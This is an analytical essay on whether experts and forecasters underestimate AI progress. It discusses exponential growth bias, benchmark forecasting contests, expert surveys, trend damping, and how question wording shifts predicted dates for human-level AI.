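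Errors also look different when measured in time, because forecasts of dates don't produce the very large ratios that forecasts of amounts do. In the Swiss experiment, the median answer of 15,000 cases on day 30 was too low by a factor of 67. The true curve passes 15,000 on about day 12, so the same error amounts to 18 days. The benefit of slowing the disease can likewise be stated as 986,000 fewer cases after 30 days or as 50 extra days before the country reaches a million cases.

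That alone would not prevent a large error by someone who extended a straight line to a known target. If the time horizon starts at one hour and doubles every six months, it reaches 64 hours in three years. A forecaster who instead adds an hour every six months would expect this to take 31.5 years. But nobody told Meikle's participants how capable a machine must be to do most human professions, how capable machines were in 2017 or how fast they were improving. Suppose one person extends a straight line and thinks human-level AI requires a seven-hour horizon, while another compounds correctly and thinks it requires 64 hours. Both will answer "in three years", because the first person's lower requirement offsets her lower estimate of growth.

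Many people probably don't extrapolate at all when asked to predict the date of human-level AI. They may repeat what they have read or choose a round number of decades that feels about right. Unlike the bank-account question, this one doesn't force them to deal with compounding.

People may also resist a conclusion because they dislike it. *Unaware and Unaccepting* (Meikle and Bonner, 2024) describes two experiments with several hundred Americans. Participants rejected unwelcome implications of rapid progress even when they had predicted the growth rate themselves, according to the University of Kansas's *People underestimate AI capabilities due to 'exponential growth bias,' study finds*.

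One study in the dissertation, with 802 people, used a similar design. Participants estimated how far humans were ahead of or behind computers and how fast computers were improving, then learned what their estimates implied after 50 years. Someone who put humans a thousand times ahead and computer progress at 50% a year learned that computers would become about 600,000 times more intelligent than humans. Average agreement with such conclusions was 4.29 on a seven-point scale, compared with 4.54 in a second group that was asked about chimpanzees instead of humans. Meikle attributed the gap to people's wish to stay ahead of machines, but the gap is small, and people may find it less believable that computers will surpass humans than chimpanzees. Rejecting the conclusion can also be sensible, since few things grow by 50% a year for 50 years.

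### How much of a low AI forecast linear thinking could explain

Forecasters can extrapolate the time horizon from measured values, which they can't do for human-level AI. *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026), published by METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, lists these values. GPT-4, released in March 2023, completed 3.5-minute tasks half the time. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, did so for 60-minute tasks, and Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025, for 320-minute tasks.

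Imagine a forecaster in February 2025 who has only the first two values and wants to predict the best horizon in November. The two models came out 713 days apart, and November's model is another 273 days away. A straight line gives

60 + (60 − 3.5) × 273/713 ≈ 82 minutes

and a constant doubling time gives

60 × (60/3.5)^(273/713) ≈ 178 minutes

The straight-line extrapolation is about two doublings below 320. Compounding correctly would have closed 1.1 doublings of that gap and left about 0.85, so linear thinking explains a little over half of it. The rest comes from faster growth, since the doubling time implied by these figures fell from about 174 days between the first two models to about 113 days between the last two.

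METR's estimate for Opus 4.5 is uncertain, with an interval from 170 to 729 minutes. The exponential forecast of 178 minutes lies just inside that interval, so some of the apparent acceleration may be measurement error. In March 2026, METR also published a correction that lowered the values for recent models by up to 20%. Taking the full 20% off Opus 4.5 alone would give 256 minutes, and the exponential forecast would then be too low by only about half a doubling.

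This is a two-point illustration made in hindsight, and a different pair of models would divide the miss differently.

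## The view that experts underestimate AI progress

Since 2021, several groups have recorded forecasts of AI progress that can now be compared with the outcomes. Most of the forecasts about language models, the technology behind ChatGPT, were too low. Ajeya Cotra, a grantmaker who often talks to AI researchers, argued in 2023 on the blog Planned Obsolescence that in 2021 most people, including researchers and superforecasters, were "systematically and severely" underestimating language models. She also argued that more surprises were coming.

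People who think experts underestimate AI progress often say that experts start from what AI systems can do now and adjust too little. One reader of Cotra's post blamed experts' conservatism and their failure to appreciate rapid exponential growth. Another replied that transport experts consistently overestimate progress. The forecasting record is much better evidence for the direction of the errors than for their cause.

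### Steinhardt's contests on MATH and MMLU

In August 2021, the research group of Jacob Steinhardt, a machine-learning professor at Berkeley, opened a contest to predict the best AI score on four benchmarks as of 30 June in each year from 2022 to 2025. One, MATH, consists of questions from American high-school mathematics contests. Another, MMLU, consists of multiple-choice questions from school, university and professional exams. The other two test how well models recognise what happens in videos, and whether they still classify images correctly after someone has altered the images to fool them.

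Between 60 and 70 people took part through Hypermind, a platform that pays forecasters for accurate probabilities. The table compares their combined forecasts for the first year with the results.

| Benchmark | Forecast for June 2022 | Best score in June 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| MATH | 12.7% | 50.3% |
| MMLU | 57.1% | 67.5% |
| Video recognition | 73.0% | 75.3% |
| Altered images | 70.4% | 66.6% |

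The results on MATH and MMLU fell outside the forecasters' 90% intervals, the ranges they thought had a 90% chance of containing the answer. Cotra notes that they had considered any score above 20% on MATH extremely unlikely. The video result was slightly better than they expected, and the result on altered images was worse.

Steinhardt had expected even less progress than the forecasters, who predicted that the best score on MATH would rise from 6.9% when the contest opened to about 52% by June 2025. He wrote at the time that he was not sure his own range would have reached 50%. He thought he expected faster progress than most of his colleagues, so he concluded that the typical researcher would have been even further off. That is plausible, but nobody had collected those colleagues' forecasts in advance.

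The forecasters may not have tried very hard, because the prizes came to only about $20 per person per question. Hypermind also limited how wide a distribution they could enter. But Steinhardt had also paid about $2,500 for a forecast from Samotsvety, a forecasting group with a good track record, which faced no such limit. Samotsvety gave only about a 25% chance that the best MATH score in 2026 would be higher than the score actually reached in June 2022.

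Forecasts improved in the second year. In *AI forecasting two years in*, Steinhardt (2023) compares several groups' predictions for June 2023. By then the best score on MATH was 69.6%, and GPT-4 had reached 86.4% on MMLU. The MATH result fell at the 41st percentile of the distribution Steinhardt had registered in July 2022, and the MMLU result at the 66th, so he was slightly too high on MATH and slightly too low on MMLU. He judged that Metaculus users did slightly better than he did. The Hypermind forecasters did well on MATH, but the MMLU result again fell far outside the range they predicted.

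Steinhardt suggests that experts who choose to register a forecast may be better forecasters than those who don't. The experts he had in mind a year earlier had also given their views in hallway conversations, while the new forecasts were formal and carried small rewards for accuracy. Some forecasters had probably learned from the first year's miss, since a participant in another tournament cited it as a warning not to underestimate progress.

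His own reasoning shows that a forecast based on a list of foreseeable improvements can be too low even when every item is right, because the list omits unforeseen ones. He listed specific improvements that could raise the MATH score and thought that together they might easily add 14 percentage points. The score rose by about 18, and he later realised that he had left out an important cause, the extra data on which developers train larger models. His final forecast was still slightly too high, presumably because he had also considered the overall pace of progress.

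### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

Between June and October 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament on threats to humanity. The 169 participants included superforecasters and experts on AI, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics. The institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* grades their forecasts on the 38 of the 172 questions that had answers by mid-2025, and finds that both experts and superforecasters underestimated AI progress.

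The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probabilities each group assigned to what happened on four AI questions. Three were about benchmark scores, including QuALITY, a test of reading comprehension. The fourth was about when AI would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students. AI systems reached the gold-medal standard in July 2025.

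| Outcome | Domain experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score on MMLU | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score on QuALITY | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Olympiad gold by 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

Even a perfectly calibrated forecaster would not average 100% here. Suppose each figure is the probability of at least as much progress as actually occurred. Outcomes should land above and below a calibrated forecaster's median equally often, so over many questions these figures should average about 50%. Both groups were well below that, but on only four questions. If the questions were independent, a calibrated forecaster would average m or less over n questions with a probability of

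(nm)^n / n!

as long as nm is no more than 1. That comes to about 4% for the experts' average and 0.1% for the superforecasters'. If one surprise drove all four results, however, they would amount to a single question, and the chances would be about 25% and 10%.

The real figures are probably in between, because two of the questions were about mathematics and the same advances in language models helped with all four. The tournament is therefore fairly good evidence that superforecasters underestimated AI progress in this period, and weaker evidence that the experts did.

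Steinhardt looked at how the MATH forecasts changed during the tournament. In the first stage, around July 2022, the superforecasters gave only a 5% chance that the best score in 2024 would exceed 55%. Google's Minerva model reached 50% at about the time those forecasts were due. The superforecasters raised their forecasts in the second stage. The AI experts, who may have heard about Minerva sooner, ended with a median of 80%.

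Researchers also underestimated language models on tasks that are harder to score. Cotra cites a survey of machine-learning experts that Katja Grace of the research group AI Impacts conducted in mid-2022, a few months before ChatGPT's release. The respondents expected it to take years before AI could write a high-school history essay, or answer easily looked-up factual questions better than an expert. By Cotra's account, ChatGPT and GPT-4 could do both within months. In a similar survey from 2016, the experts had overestimated progress in some cases and underestimated it in others.

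### Newer forecasts in biology and programming

The Forecasting Research Institute (2025) also asked 46 biosecurity experts and 22 top forecasters about the risk of a human-caused epidemic. Their answers implied that recent AI capabilities could make such an epidemic two to five times as likely. Most of the experts had expected AI to cross one critical threshold no earlier than 2030, but it did so in early 2025.

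An error of about five years is large, but it concerns a single threshold. Biosecurity experts also may not know much about AI. If they underestimated what the models of the time could already do, their forecasts would have been too late even if they had judged the speed of progress correctly.

The Forecasting Research Institute's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel surveys AI scientists, economists, policy researchers, people in the industry and superforecasters every month. In late 2025 it asked them about LiveCodeBench Pro Hard, a benchmark of difficult programming problems. The median expert predicted a best score of 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. After the survey closed, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33% on one set of the problems. The institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* concludes that the median expert is probably "substantially underestimating"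 AI progress.

The size of that error is less certain than its direction. As a reader of the institute's post pointed out, the set the forecasters saw contained only 15 problems. The best four models had each solved one, the experts' median forecast for 2026 amounted to about two, and GPT-5.2 solved five. A score of 33% on 15 problems has a standard error of about 12 percentage points, and because the forecast was for the best score of any model, one model's lucky run could raise the result. The earlier models had solved three different problems between them, which suggests that AI was already closer to five than any one model's score implied.

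Another of the panel's forecasts may soon prove too low. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that, before the survey closed, a new model came within 20 minutes of the median expert's time-horizon forecast for the end of 2026.

These newer results share a weakness because they came in before the forecast deadlines. A score that passes the forecast for 2030 shows immediately that the forecast was too low, but slower progress than expected can't be confirmed until 2030. For several years, then, the known results will contain too many underestimates, even if the forecasts are unbiased. The tournament, for example, asked whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will affirm by 2030 that artificial general intelligence exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and experts 9%. If he affirmed it next year, both forecasts would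 look far too low, but if he didn't, we would learn little about their accuracy before the deadline.

The Olympiad question has the same problem because it asked for a year, unlike the tournament's benchmark questions and Steinhardt's contests, which had fixed dates. Leaving out the Olympiad question raises the experts' average only to 30% and the superforecasters' to 12%, so early results can't explain most of the tournament's low forecasts. Early results are a bigger concern for the biology threshold and the expert panel. More resolved forecasts would help, and Sarma and colleagues name the lack of them as one of the field's main weaknesses.

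Cotra's warning about further surprises has proved partly right. Epoch AI found that the median forecasts in the open survey about 2025 were close on most benchmarks, but they were 20 points too low on a test of cybersecurity skills.

### Whether anchoring caused the low forecasts

Some details fit insufficient adjustment well. In July 2022, the Hypermind forecasters' median for MMLU a year later was 72.5%, five points above the best published score of 67.5%. Steinhardt pointed out at the time that combining two existing systems, Minerva and Chinchilla, would already give 74.2%, which was higher than the forecast. One contestant guessed that Hypermind had made the forecasts worse by plotting the current scores, which would have anchored uninformed forecasters downwards. Everyone saw the same plot, so there is no comparison group to test this guess.

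The panel's programming forecasts also look close to a straight line. The best models had solved one problem in 15, or about 7%. The median expert expected that share to rise by about seven percentage points by 2026, then by about five points a year until 2030.

But the MATH forecasts from 2021 do not look linear. Starting from 6.9%, the Hypermind forecasters predicted 12.7% in 2022, 21% in 2023, 31% in 2024 and 52% in 2025. Each gain is larger than the one before, and the whole path amounts to growth of about two thirds a year. They expected compounding, and what they missed was a jump. Until Minerva, the best published score was still about 7%. Google published Minerva's result on 30 June 2022, the very day for which the contestants had made their first forecasts. If Google had waited one more day, 12.7% would have been too high. (The forecast for 2023 would still have been far too low.)

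A jump like this suggests that forecasters failed to foresee new methods. In January 2021, the paper introducing MATH reported that accuracy was rising very slowly with model size and that substantial progress would need better algorithms. A forecaster who extrapolated that trend correctly would have predicted a very low score, but she could have allowed for a jump without knowing which method would produce it. A reader of Steinhardt's first review recalled LAMBADA, an older language benchmark on which the best score rose from 7.3% to 49% within a year of its introduction. Cases like that were good reason to give MATH a much wider range of possible scores. Failing to look at them is a mistake, but a different one from adjusting too little.

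Forecasters also underestimated how much companies would spend. Both groups in the tournament predicted that the most expensive training run of 2030 would cost roughly $100 million to $180 million, whereas Cotra expected one to pass $1 billion by 2025. Hadshar's *XPT forecasts on some direct approach model inputs* likewise shows that the tournament's forecasts implied much slower growth in spending than Epoch AI assumed. Forecasters who expect smaller budgets will expect weaker models, even if they know exactly what each budget can buy.

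This may only replace anchoring on benchmark scores with anchoring on budgets, because she could have started from the current cost of training and adjusted too little. According to a reader of Cotra's post, the experts' spending forecasts started out much higher than the superforecasters' and came down after discussion. Anchoring on current budgets doesn't explain why the experts moved closer to those budgets after hearing more arguments, which suggests that something else also affected their forecasts. Persuasion and deference to people with a reputation for accuracy are both better explanations.

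Superforecasters may also have been cautious by habit. Most earned their reputation on questions about world politics, where things often stay the same. Expecting little change would have worked well in most of the tournament too. Over all 38 questions, individual participants failed to beat a rule that always predicted no change. The institute attributes this partly to the many questions about unlikely events and slow-moving quantities.

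The climate technology questions support this explanation for the difference between the two groups. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 per kilogram in 2024, while the superforecasters had predicted $4.50 and the experts $3.50. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured 0.01 million tonnes that year, while the superforecasters had predicted 0.32 million and the experts 0.60 million. The superforecasters expected less progress than the experts did on both climate questions and all four AI questions, so their forecasts were more accurate than the experts' on climate but less accurate on AI.

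The same results make it hard to blame the low AI forecasts on a general tendency to stay close to current figures. The superforecasters answered both sets of questions, and they overestimated carbon removal by a factor of 32. Open Philanthropy analyzed other forecasts and found a similar split, in which people underestimated progress on benchmarks but overestimated computing power and the number of research papers.

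Someone who favours the anchoring explanation could reply that people have different anchors for different technologies. For instance, forecasters of carbon removal may have started from the ambitious targets that companies announce rather than from the amount captured so far. That could be true, but you can explain any error by choosing a suitable anchor afterwards.

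## The view that errors run both ways and can be reasonable

A forecast can be low because the forecaster expects growth to slow, not because she stopped adjusting too soon. Suppose again that the time horizon is one hour today and doubles every six months. She may know that this leads to 64 hours in three years, but think each six-month period will bring 10% fewer doublings than the one before. She then expects 0.9 doublings in the first period, 0.81 in the second, and about 4.2 over the three years, which gives a horizon of about 19 hours. The median person in Levy and Tasoff's study would also answer about 19 hours, but because they neglect part of the compounding rather than because they expect a slowdown.

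Some people doubt that experts have a general bias towards underestimating AI progress. They argue that it is usually sensible to expect growth to slow. They can also point to plenty of AI forecasts that were about right or too high.

### Why people flatten trends

Psychologists call this flattening "trend damping". When people predict the next values from a graph of past ones, their forecasts tend to fall below a rising trend and above a falling one. Lawrence and Makridakis (1989), in *Factors affecting judgmental forecasts and confidence intervals*, studied this with 350 MBA students and 18 series that differed in trend and randomness. The students' forecasts handled the trend differently from those of simple regression, the standard method of fitting a line to data. Lawrence and Makridakis wrote that damping "appears to reflect a good deal of common sense".

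The usual explanation was insufficient adjustment, with the last point on the graph as the anchor. Harvey and Reimers (2013), in *Trend Damping*, tested this in three experiments. For the first, they collected 793 sets of answers online. Participants played an adviser to a company, saw its sales over 50 periods and clicked on the graph to predict the next eight. The sales followed the curve

y = 50 + 300 · (x/50)^k

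plus some random noise, where y is the height on the screen in pixels, x is the period and k sets the shape. The curve gets steeper if k is above 1 and flatter if k is below 1. Every curve reached 350 pixels at the last observation, so the supposed anchor was about the same each time. Eight periods later, the curve with k = 2 is at about 454 pixels and the curve with k = 0.2 at only 359. Someone who starts from 350 and stops too soon will be too low on both.

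In the first two experiments, people's forecasts were too low on steep series but too high on series that were already flattening or had shallow slopes. Insufficient adjustment from the last point can't produce a forecast that is too high on a rising curve. A different anchor, such as a straight line through the most recent points, would produce forecasts that are too low on steepening curves and too high on flattening ones, but it would not obviously explain why people also overshot series with shallow slopes.

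Forecasts for the same curve also depended on which other curves a participant had seen. This suggested that people were simply moving their forecasts towards the average of the curves in the session, so in the third experiment each person forecast a single series. Both errors remained, though the overshooting was weaker. Harvey and Reimers concluded that people have learned from everyday life how fast things typically grow, and pull their forecasts towards that rate.

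This habit of damping trends helps when forecasting real data. Plant and animal populations, tumours and the spread of new technologies often grow almost exponentially at first, then level off as they run short of room, food or customers. Harvey and Reimers cite a comparison on 1,001 real series from a forecasting competition, in which statistical forecasts of more distant values became more accurate when the method damped the trend. A later competition with 3,003 series confirmed this result. People in experiments also damp more when the data are noisy, as they should, because the trend is harder to infer from noisy data.

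The competitions show that damping reduces error over thousands of series. But a particular series can keep growing for a long time, so none of this shows that damping is right for AI.

### Benchmarks that stop at 100%

Some AI series have to level off. The simplest curve for a benchmark score is the logistic, which looks exponential at the bottom and flattens towards a ceiling. If a model starts at 10% and its ratio of right to wrong answers doubles every six months, its score is

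s(t) = 100 / (1 + 9 · 2^(−t/d))

where d is six months. Suppose two forecasters see the score rise from 10% to 18% in the first six months. One expects the same percentage growth every six months, and the other expects the same number of points.

| Months | Actual score | Constant percentage growth | Straight line |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 18% | 18% | 18% |
| 12 | 31% | 33% | 26% |
| 18 | 47% | 60% | 35% |
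| 24 | 64% | 109% | 43% |
| 36 | 88% | 361% | 59% |

Pure exponential extrapolation works better than a straight line for the first year, but its forecasts are absurd after two. The straight line is too low throughout the table, though it can become too high if the forecaster redraws it from the latest gain. The score rises 14 points between months 24 and 30, from 64% to 78%, and another 14 points would take it to 92% at month 36, which is too high. So a forecaster who always extends the latest gain will underestimate scores on a new benchmark and overestimate them on an old one.

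SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing problems in real software, may be an example of forecasters overestimating progress on an old benchmark. *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario of AI progress from 2025 to 2027, predicted that the best score would rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025. According to the AI Futures Project, which published the scenario, it reached only 74.5%. Respondents to the open survey about 2025 also overestimated the score on this benchmark by seven points. Forecasters had been far too low on MATH, where the best score was about 7% when Steinhardt's contest opened. But a high starting score doesn't reliably lead to overestimates, since the Hypermind forecasters were too low on MMLU in 2023 even though the best model already had 67.5%.

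The ceiling is also a feature of the test, not the technology, because a model can keep improving after it has answered every question correctly. Time horizons and revenue have no such ceiling, so a forecaster who expects them to level off needs another reason, such as a shortage of money, chips or electricity.

### What researchers predicted in 2016

In 2016 Katja Grace asked 352 AI researchers when AI would reach each of 32 milestones, from folding laundry to writing a best-selling novel. Seven years later, Scott Alexander, in *Through a Glass Darkly*, compared their median dates with what had happened. By his count, AI had reached six milestones earlier than expected, while six others had come later or not yet happened. Only one result fell outside the researchers' 90% range. They had predicted that AI would write a good high-school history essay in 2023, which he judged correct.

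The six early milestones and the six overdue ones come from different parts of the list. All six early ones were among the 15 with a median date of 2026. If each of those 15 had an even chance of being reached within ten years, and the same chance each year until then, AI would reach about 38% of them, or about six, within seven years. These early arrivals are therefore no sign of underestimation. Eleven other milestones had a median date of 2023 or earlier. AI had reached five of them, each within about a year of the predicted date, and six were overdue, which is also roughly what a calibrated group would expect.

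Levermore (2023), in *Scoring forecasts from the 2016 "Expert Survey on Progress in AI"*, tested whether the researchers would have done better with earlier or later dates, and found that shifting all their dates either way would have made their scores worse. He used the Brier score, the average squared difference between the probability someone gave and the result, counted as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower is better, and always saying 50% scores 0.25. The researchers scored 0.21. They would have scored 0.26 if they had expected every milestone to take 1.5 times as long, and 0.29 if they had expected every milestone 1.5 times sooner.

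These scores depend on a few judgement calls. Levermore first published a score of 0.19 for the researchers, then changed it after Alexander disputed some of his verdicts, including whether AI had beaten the best players of the video game StarCraft. The two also disagreed about the history essay. Levermore calculated that if he had accepted the essay because of a chatbot that Microsoft released slightly after his deadline, the score would have risen to 0.24, barely better than answering 50% to everything. Even then, moving all the dates earlier or later would have made the score worse (0.29 either way).

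Some milestones may count as overdue only because of how the forecasts were scored. Grace asked when a task would be feasible for a leading laboratory that chose to work on it, but Levermore could only check whether someone had publicly done it. AI had not beaten the best humans at the video game Angry Birds, for instance, but he thought this was mainly because no laboratory had seriously tried. If the researchers were right that it was feasible, their errors lean more towards underestimating progress than the score suggests.

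They may also have been too cautious about the distant milestones. Their median date for matching the top competitors in the Putnam, a mathematics contest for university students, was 2051. That was probably far too late, because AI systems reached gold-medal standard at the school Olympiad in 2025. The 15 milestones with a median date of 2026 are now due, and scoring them would be a much better test than either check from 2023.

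### The same questions in 2022

In Grace's 2022 survey, which Cotra cited as a case of underestimation, mostly new respondents answered the same questions. Alexander calls the results abysmal. AI reached nine milestones before the researchers' median dates. None could yet have come late, because the earliest median date was 2024 and Alexander was writing in 2023. The early ones are harder to excuse. The researchers predicted that AI would beat top poker players in 2027, but a program had already done so in 2019. They expected five other milestones to take four to ten years, and ChatGPT met them within about three months.

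This was clearly underestimation, but anchoring on present capabilities is a strange explanation, since many respondents evidently didn't know what those capabilities were. Alexander suspects that researchers pick a number of years that sounds right for a hard but possible task, and would pick much the same number whenever they were asked. The answers partly fit this, since the median milestone's predicted date moved three years later over the six years between the surveys.

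Giving the same number of years in every forecast can be rational. If a breakthrough has a constant 10% chance of arriving each year, the median wait is between six and seven years, even after a long period without one. A predicted date that keeps receding therefore doesn't by itself show that a forecaster is biased, though this reasoning can't justify a prediction of 2027 for something that happened in 2019.

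If Alexander is right, the good result in 2016 was partly luck. A habitual answer of "about six years" looks accurate when progress takes about six years and far too long when it takes three months, so the direction of the error depends on which period someone checks.

### Forecasts that were too fast

*AI 2027* is the best-documented forecast that predicted faster AI progress than occurred. Eli Lifland, a co-author, said in AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026) that its timeline was close to lead author Daniel Kokotajlo's median when they began, so it wasn't written as a deliberately extreme case. In early 2026 the AI Futures Project graded the predictions for 2025 and found that measurable progress had run at about 65% of the forecast pace, at which a year of the scenario would take about 18 months. By July the project put the figure nearer 75%.

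How far progress appears to lag the scenario depends on how you average the predictions. Seven of the 15 graded predictions were about computing power, where progress was mostly on pace. Counting each prediction equally gives a mean of 75% of the predicted pace and a median of 84%. The AI Futures Project preferred to average over categories, which gives 58% to 66%, because it thinks computing power is a weaker sign than capabilities of how close advanced AI is.

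The scenario's errors go both ways. OpenAI's annualised revenue reached about $20 billion, while the scenario predicted $18 billion, and one of the authors later wrote on the blog Second Thoughts that revenue had since moved further ahead. OpenAI's valuation reached $500 billion about four months later than predicted. Time horizons progressed at 104% of the pace in a central run of the authors' model, but at 66% of the pace of their published curve, which contained an error.

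The scenario did badly at predicting how much AI would speed up the writing of software for AI research, and much of the error came from a starting value that was too high. The authors' later estimate of the speedup in late 2025 was about the same as their original estimate for early 2025. In a reply to a reader, they explained that they had published before METR's experiment, in which experienced programmers took longer to finish tasks when they could use AI. A forecaster who understands compounding can still overestimate progress by starting from too high a value.

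Other people overestimated progress by far more. *2025 in AI predictions* lists Elon Musk's claim that AI would probably be smarter than any single human in 2025, and the programmer Victor Taelin's offer to bet up to 100,000 that by the end of the year a system could prove theorems as competently as he does. It judges Musk's claim mostly false and Taelin's prediction false. But bold public claims are a poor sample of expert opinion, and Kokotajlo and his co-authors are known for expecting fast progress. Their overestimates show that AI forecasters don't all err in the same direction, but the superforecasters' predictions in the 2022 tournament were still too low.

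Forecasters have also revised their views in both directions. On Metaculus, the date for an AI that can pass a school exam, play video games and do well in a Turing test started at 2055 and fell to 2033 after OpenAI released GPT-3. As Alexander recounts, users then added back about 15 years for no apparent reason before cutting the date again in April 2022, when Google published results from a larger model. ChatGPT and GPT-4 hardly changed the forecast. The AI Futures Project's timelines got longer during 2025. Someone who always adjusted too little would keep revising in the same direction as the evidence came in, so these swings look more like noise and overreaction.

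### Which questions people ask

Suppose forecasters correctly give each of 100 tasks a 20% chance that AI will be able to do it within a year, and a year later AI can do 20 of them. A writer looking back on the year remembers 15 of those 20, because they made the news, and adds 15 that AI still can't do. AI can do half the tasks in her review, compared with forecasts of 20%, so the forecasters look far too pessimistic even though they were perfectly calibrated.

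This problem affects anyone who collects surprises after the event. It doesn't affect the scoring of Steinhardt's contests or the 2022 tournament, because their organisers chose the questions first and the forecasters knew which benchmarks they were predicting. But it does affect how people use the results. AI did worse than expected on one of the four benchmarks in Steinhardt's first contest, so someone who retells only the MATH result makes the forecasters look more one-sided than they were.

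Even questions chosen in advance may not represent AI progress as a whole. Organisers like widely followed benchmarks, and developers have a reason to train models for these. Progress on them will then probably be faster than on tasks that attract no attention. A forecaster who ignores this makes a mistake about the benchmark, but may not make the same mistake about robots that fold laundry. Levermore judged that progress in text and programming had been faster than the 2016 researchers expected, and that progress in games and robotics had been slower.

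Lists of prominent benchmarks make forecasters look too pessimistic about AI in general, but a broad list like Grace's makes them look too optimistic because it includes tasks that nobody bothers to attempt. Levermore guessed that if the top laboratories had spent a year on four of the unmet milestones, including laundry and Angry Birds, they would have had a 40–50% chance of achieving two.

Benchmark forecasts can also mislead about advanced AI. As Epoch AI points out, someone may expect HLMI to arrive late because she doubts that benchmarks measure progress towards it, rather than because she expects scores to rise slowly.

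### When growth hasn't slowed yet

But damping helps only if the series levels off. A forecaster who damps a series every year while it is still doubling will repeat the same error until growth slows. With the 10% slowdown from the start of this section, her forecasts are too low by about 18% one year ahead and by a factor of 3.4 three years ahead. Anyone who expected a slowdown in METR's time horizons would have made larger errors, because the doubling time appeared to get shorter.

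Cotra's 2020 report on when AI might do everything as well as humans shows how much setting a growth rate too low can distort a forecast. In a later retrospective, which a reader quoted beneath the AI Futures Project's grading, Alexander wrote that she was close on spending and the price of computing power, but put improvement in algorithms at 30% a year when it was more like 200%. Over five years, the first rate multiplies efficiency by 3.7 and the second by 243. Cotra had rounded the rate down and said it was the input she was least sure of. But most of the error came from her main source, which had measured progress on an easy task where developers had already made the simplest improvements.

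So whether damping was reasonable depends on why the forecaster did it, and we can't tell that from her forecast alone. It would help to also ask her how long the horizon will be in three years if it keeps doubling every six months. A person who expects a slowdown will answer 64 hours, and can then say how likely she thinks it is that the doubling continues. A person with exponential growth bias will answer something like 19 hours, even though she has been told to assume that the doubling continues.

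If a forecaster has good reasons for damping, they should also show up in the pattern of her forecasts. She should flatten a score near 100% more than a revenue figure, and a ten-year forecast more than a one-year forecast, because more can go wrong in ten years. If she flattens everything by the same amount, she is probably following a habit. If she thinks a slowdown is merely more likely than not, her ranges should still leave plenty of room for continued growth. The superforecasters gave the MATH result only a 9.3% probability, which is hard to defend as ordinary caution, although that result was a jump and not the continuation of a trend.

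Finally, a forecaster with a reasonable prior should damp less after several years in which growth didn't slow. One-year forecasts are a weak test of this, because hers are only 18% too low, or about 0.3 doublings, while METR's interval for Claude Opus 4.5 alone spans about two doublings. Her three-year forecasts would be too low by about 1.8 doublings, which is large enough to notice after a few forecasts, provided they don't all cover the same three years.

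## The view that the wording of the question makes the answer

Asking a forecaster a second question reveals her reasoning only if she reasoned her way to a forecast, and many people who answer surveys about AI may not have. A researcher who works on medical images may never have thought about the year in which machines will do every task better than people. When a survey asks her, she has to come up with an answer from whatever the survey has put in front of her, such as the years or percentages in the question or the examples she has just read. If most respondents do this, a median such as 2047 reflects the questionnaire as much as any belief about AI.

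People who hold a stable forecast should give consistent answers to equivalent questions, while people who build one from the question may not.

### Asking for a year or for a probability

The best evidence comes from the surveys of AI researchers by Katja Grace's group, AI Impacts. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) describes the group's 2023 survey of 2,778 people who had recently published in leading AI venues. Half the respondents, chosen at random, answered fixed-probabilities questions throughout, giving the number of years until HLMI would be 10%, 50% and 90% likely. The other half answered fixed-years questions throughout, giving the probability of HLMI within 10, 20 and 40 years.

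Grace and colleagues fitted a curve to each person's three answers and averaged the curves within each group. The average curve reached a 50% chance of HLMI in 17 years for the fixed-probabilities group and 34 years for the fixed-years group. People were randomly assigned to a wording, so the wording must have caused almost all of this difference. The difference is larger than the 13-year shift in the combined forecast between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, during which ChatGPT and GPT-4 were launched.

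The effect also appears in the raw answers, so the fitted curves did not create it. Adamczewski's (2024) reanalysis of the survey, *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, reports that the median person in the fixed-probabilities group expected a 50% chance of HLMI within 20 years. When the survey asked the other group for the chance of HLMI within 20 years, the median answer was 30%, and it reached 50% only at 40 years.

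The same thing happened with single occupations. Of the respondents asked for the probability that machines would be able to do a retail salesperson's whole job by 2043, half said 50% or more. Of the others, asked for the year when that probability would reach 50%, about 85% said 2043 or earlier.

The effect also appears in other surveys and among non-experts. AI Impacts' *Chance date bias* reports that fixed-years questions produced later forecasts in 2016, both from AI experts and from the Mechanical Turk workers who answered while the group was preparing the survey. Grace and colleagues found the same effect in 2022.

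Nobody has established why the wording has this effect, but someone without a firm forecast could easily produce it. Suppose she has only a vague sense that HLMI is possible in a couple of decades but far from certain. If she is asked for the probability of HLMI within 20 years, she might say 30%. If she is asked when the probability will reach 50%, she might say in 20 years. Both answers are reasonable ways to put her feeling into numbers, but they are inconsistent, because they give probabilities of 30% and 50% for the same date. The years and percentages in the questions might also act as anchors.

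Nobody knows which wording is more accurate, so Grace and colleagues give both equal weight. Their headline date of 2047 depends on that choice, since the fixed-probabilities answers alone would give 2040 and the fixed-years answers alone 2057. If HLMI arrived in 2048, the first date would be eight years too early and the second nine years too late, so someone who had used only one wording could conclude that AI researchers overestimate progress or that they underestimate it, depending on the wording.

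The survey's shorter-term questions could eventually help settle this. It used both wordings for 39 narrower tasks, most of which the respondents expected to be feasible within ten years, so someone could score the two groups separately in the early 2030s. The test would be imperfect, because the wording that produces earlier dates will score better if progress is faster than either group expected, and might score worse in a slower decade.

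The survey also rules out the most extreme version of the view, that wording alone determines respondents' answers. In 2023 even the fixed-years group expected HLMI sooner than the combined 2022 forecast of 37 years, so respondents were evidently reacting to the news as well as to the question.

### Tasks and occupations

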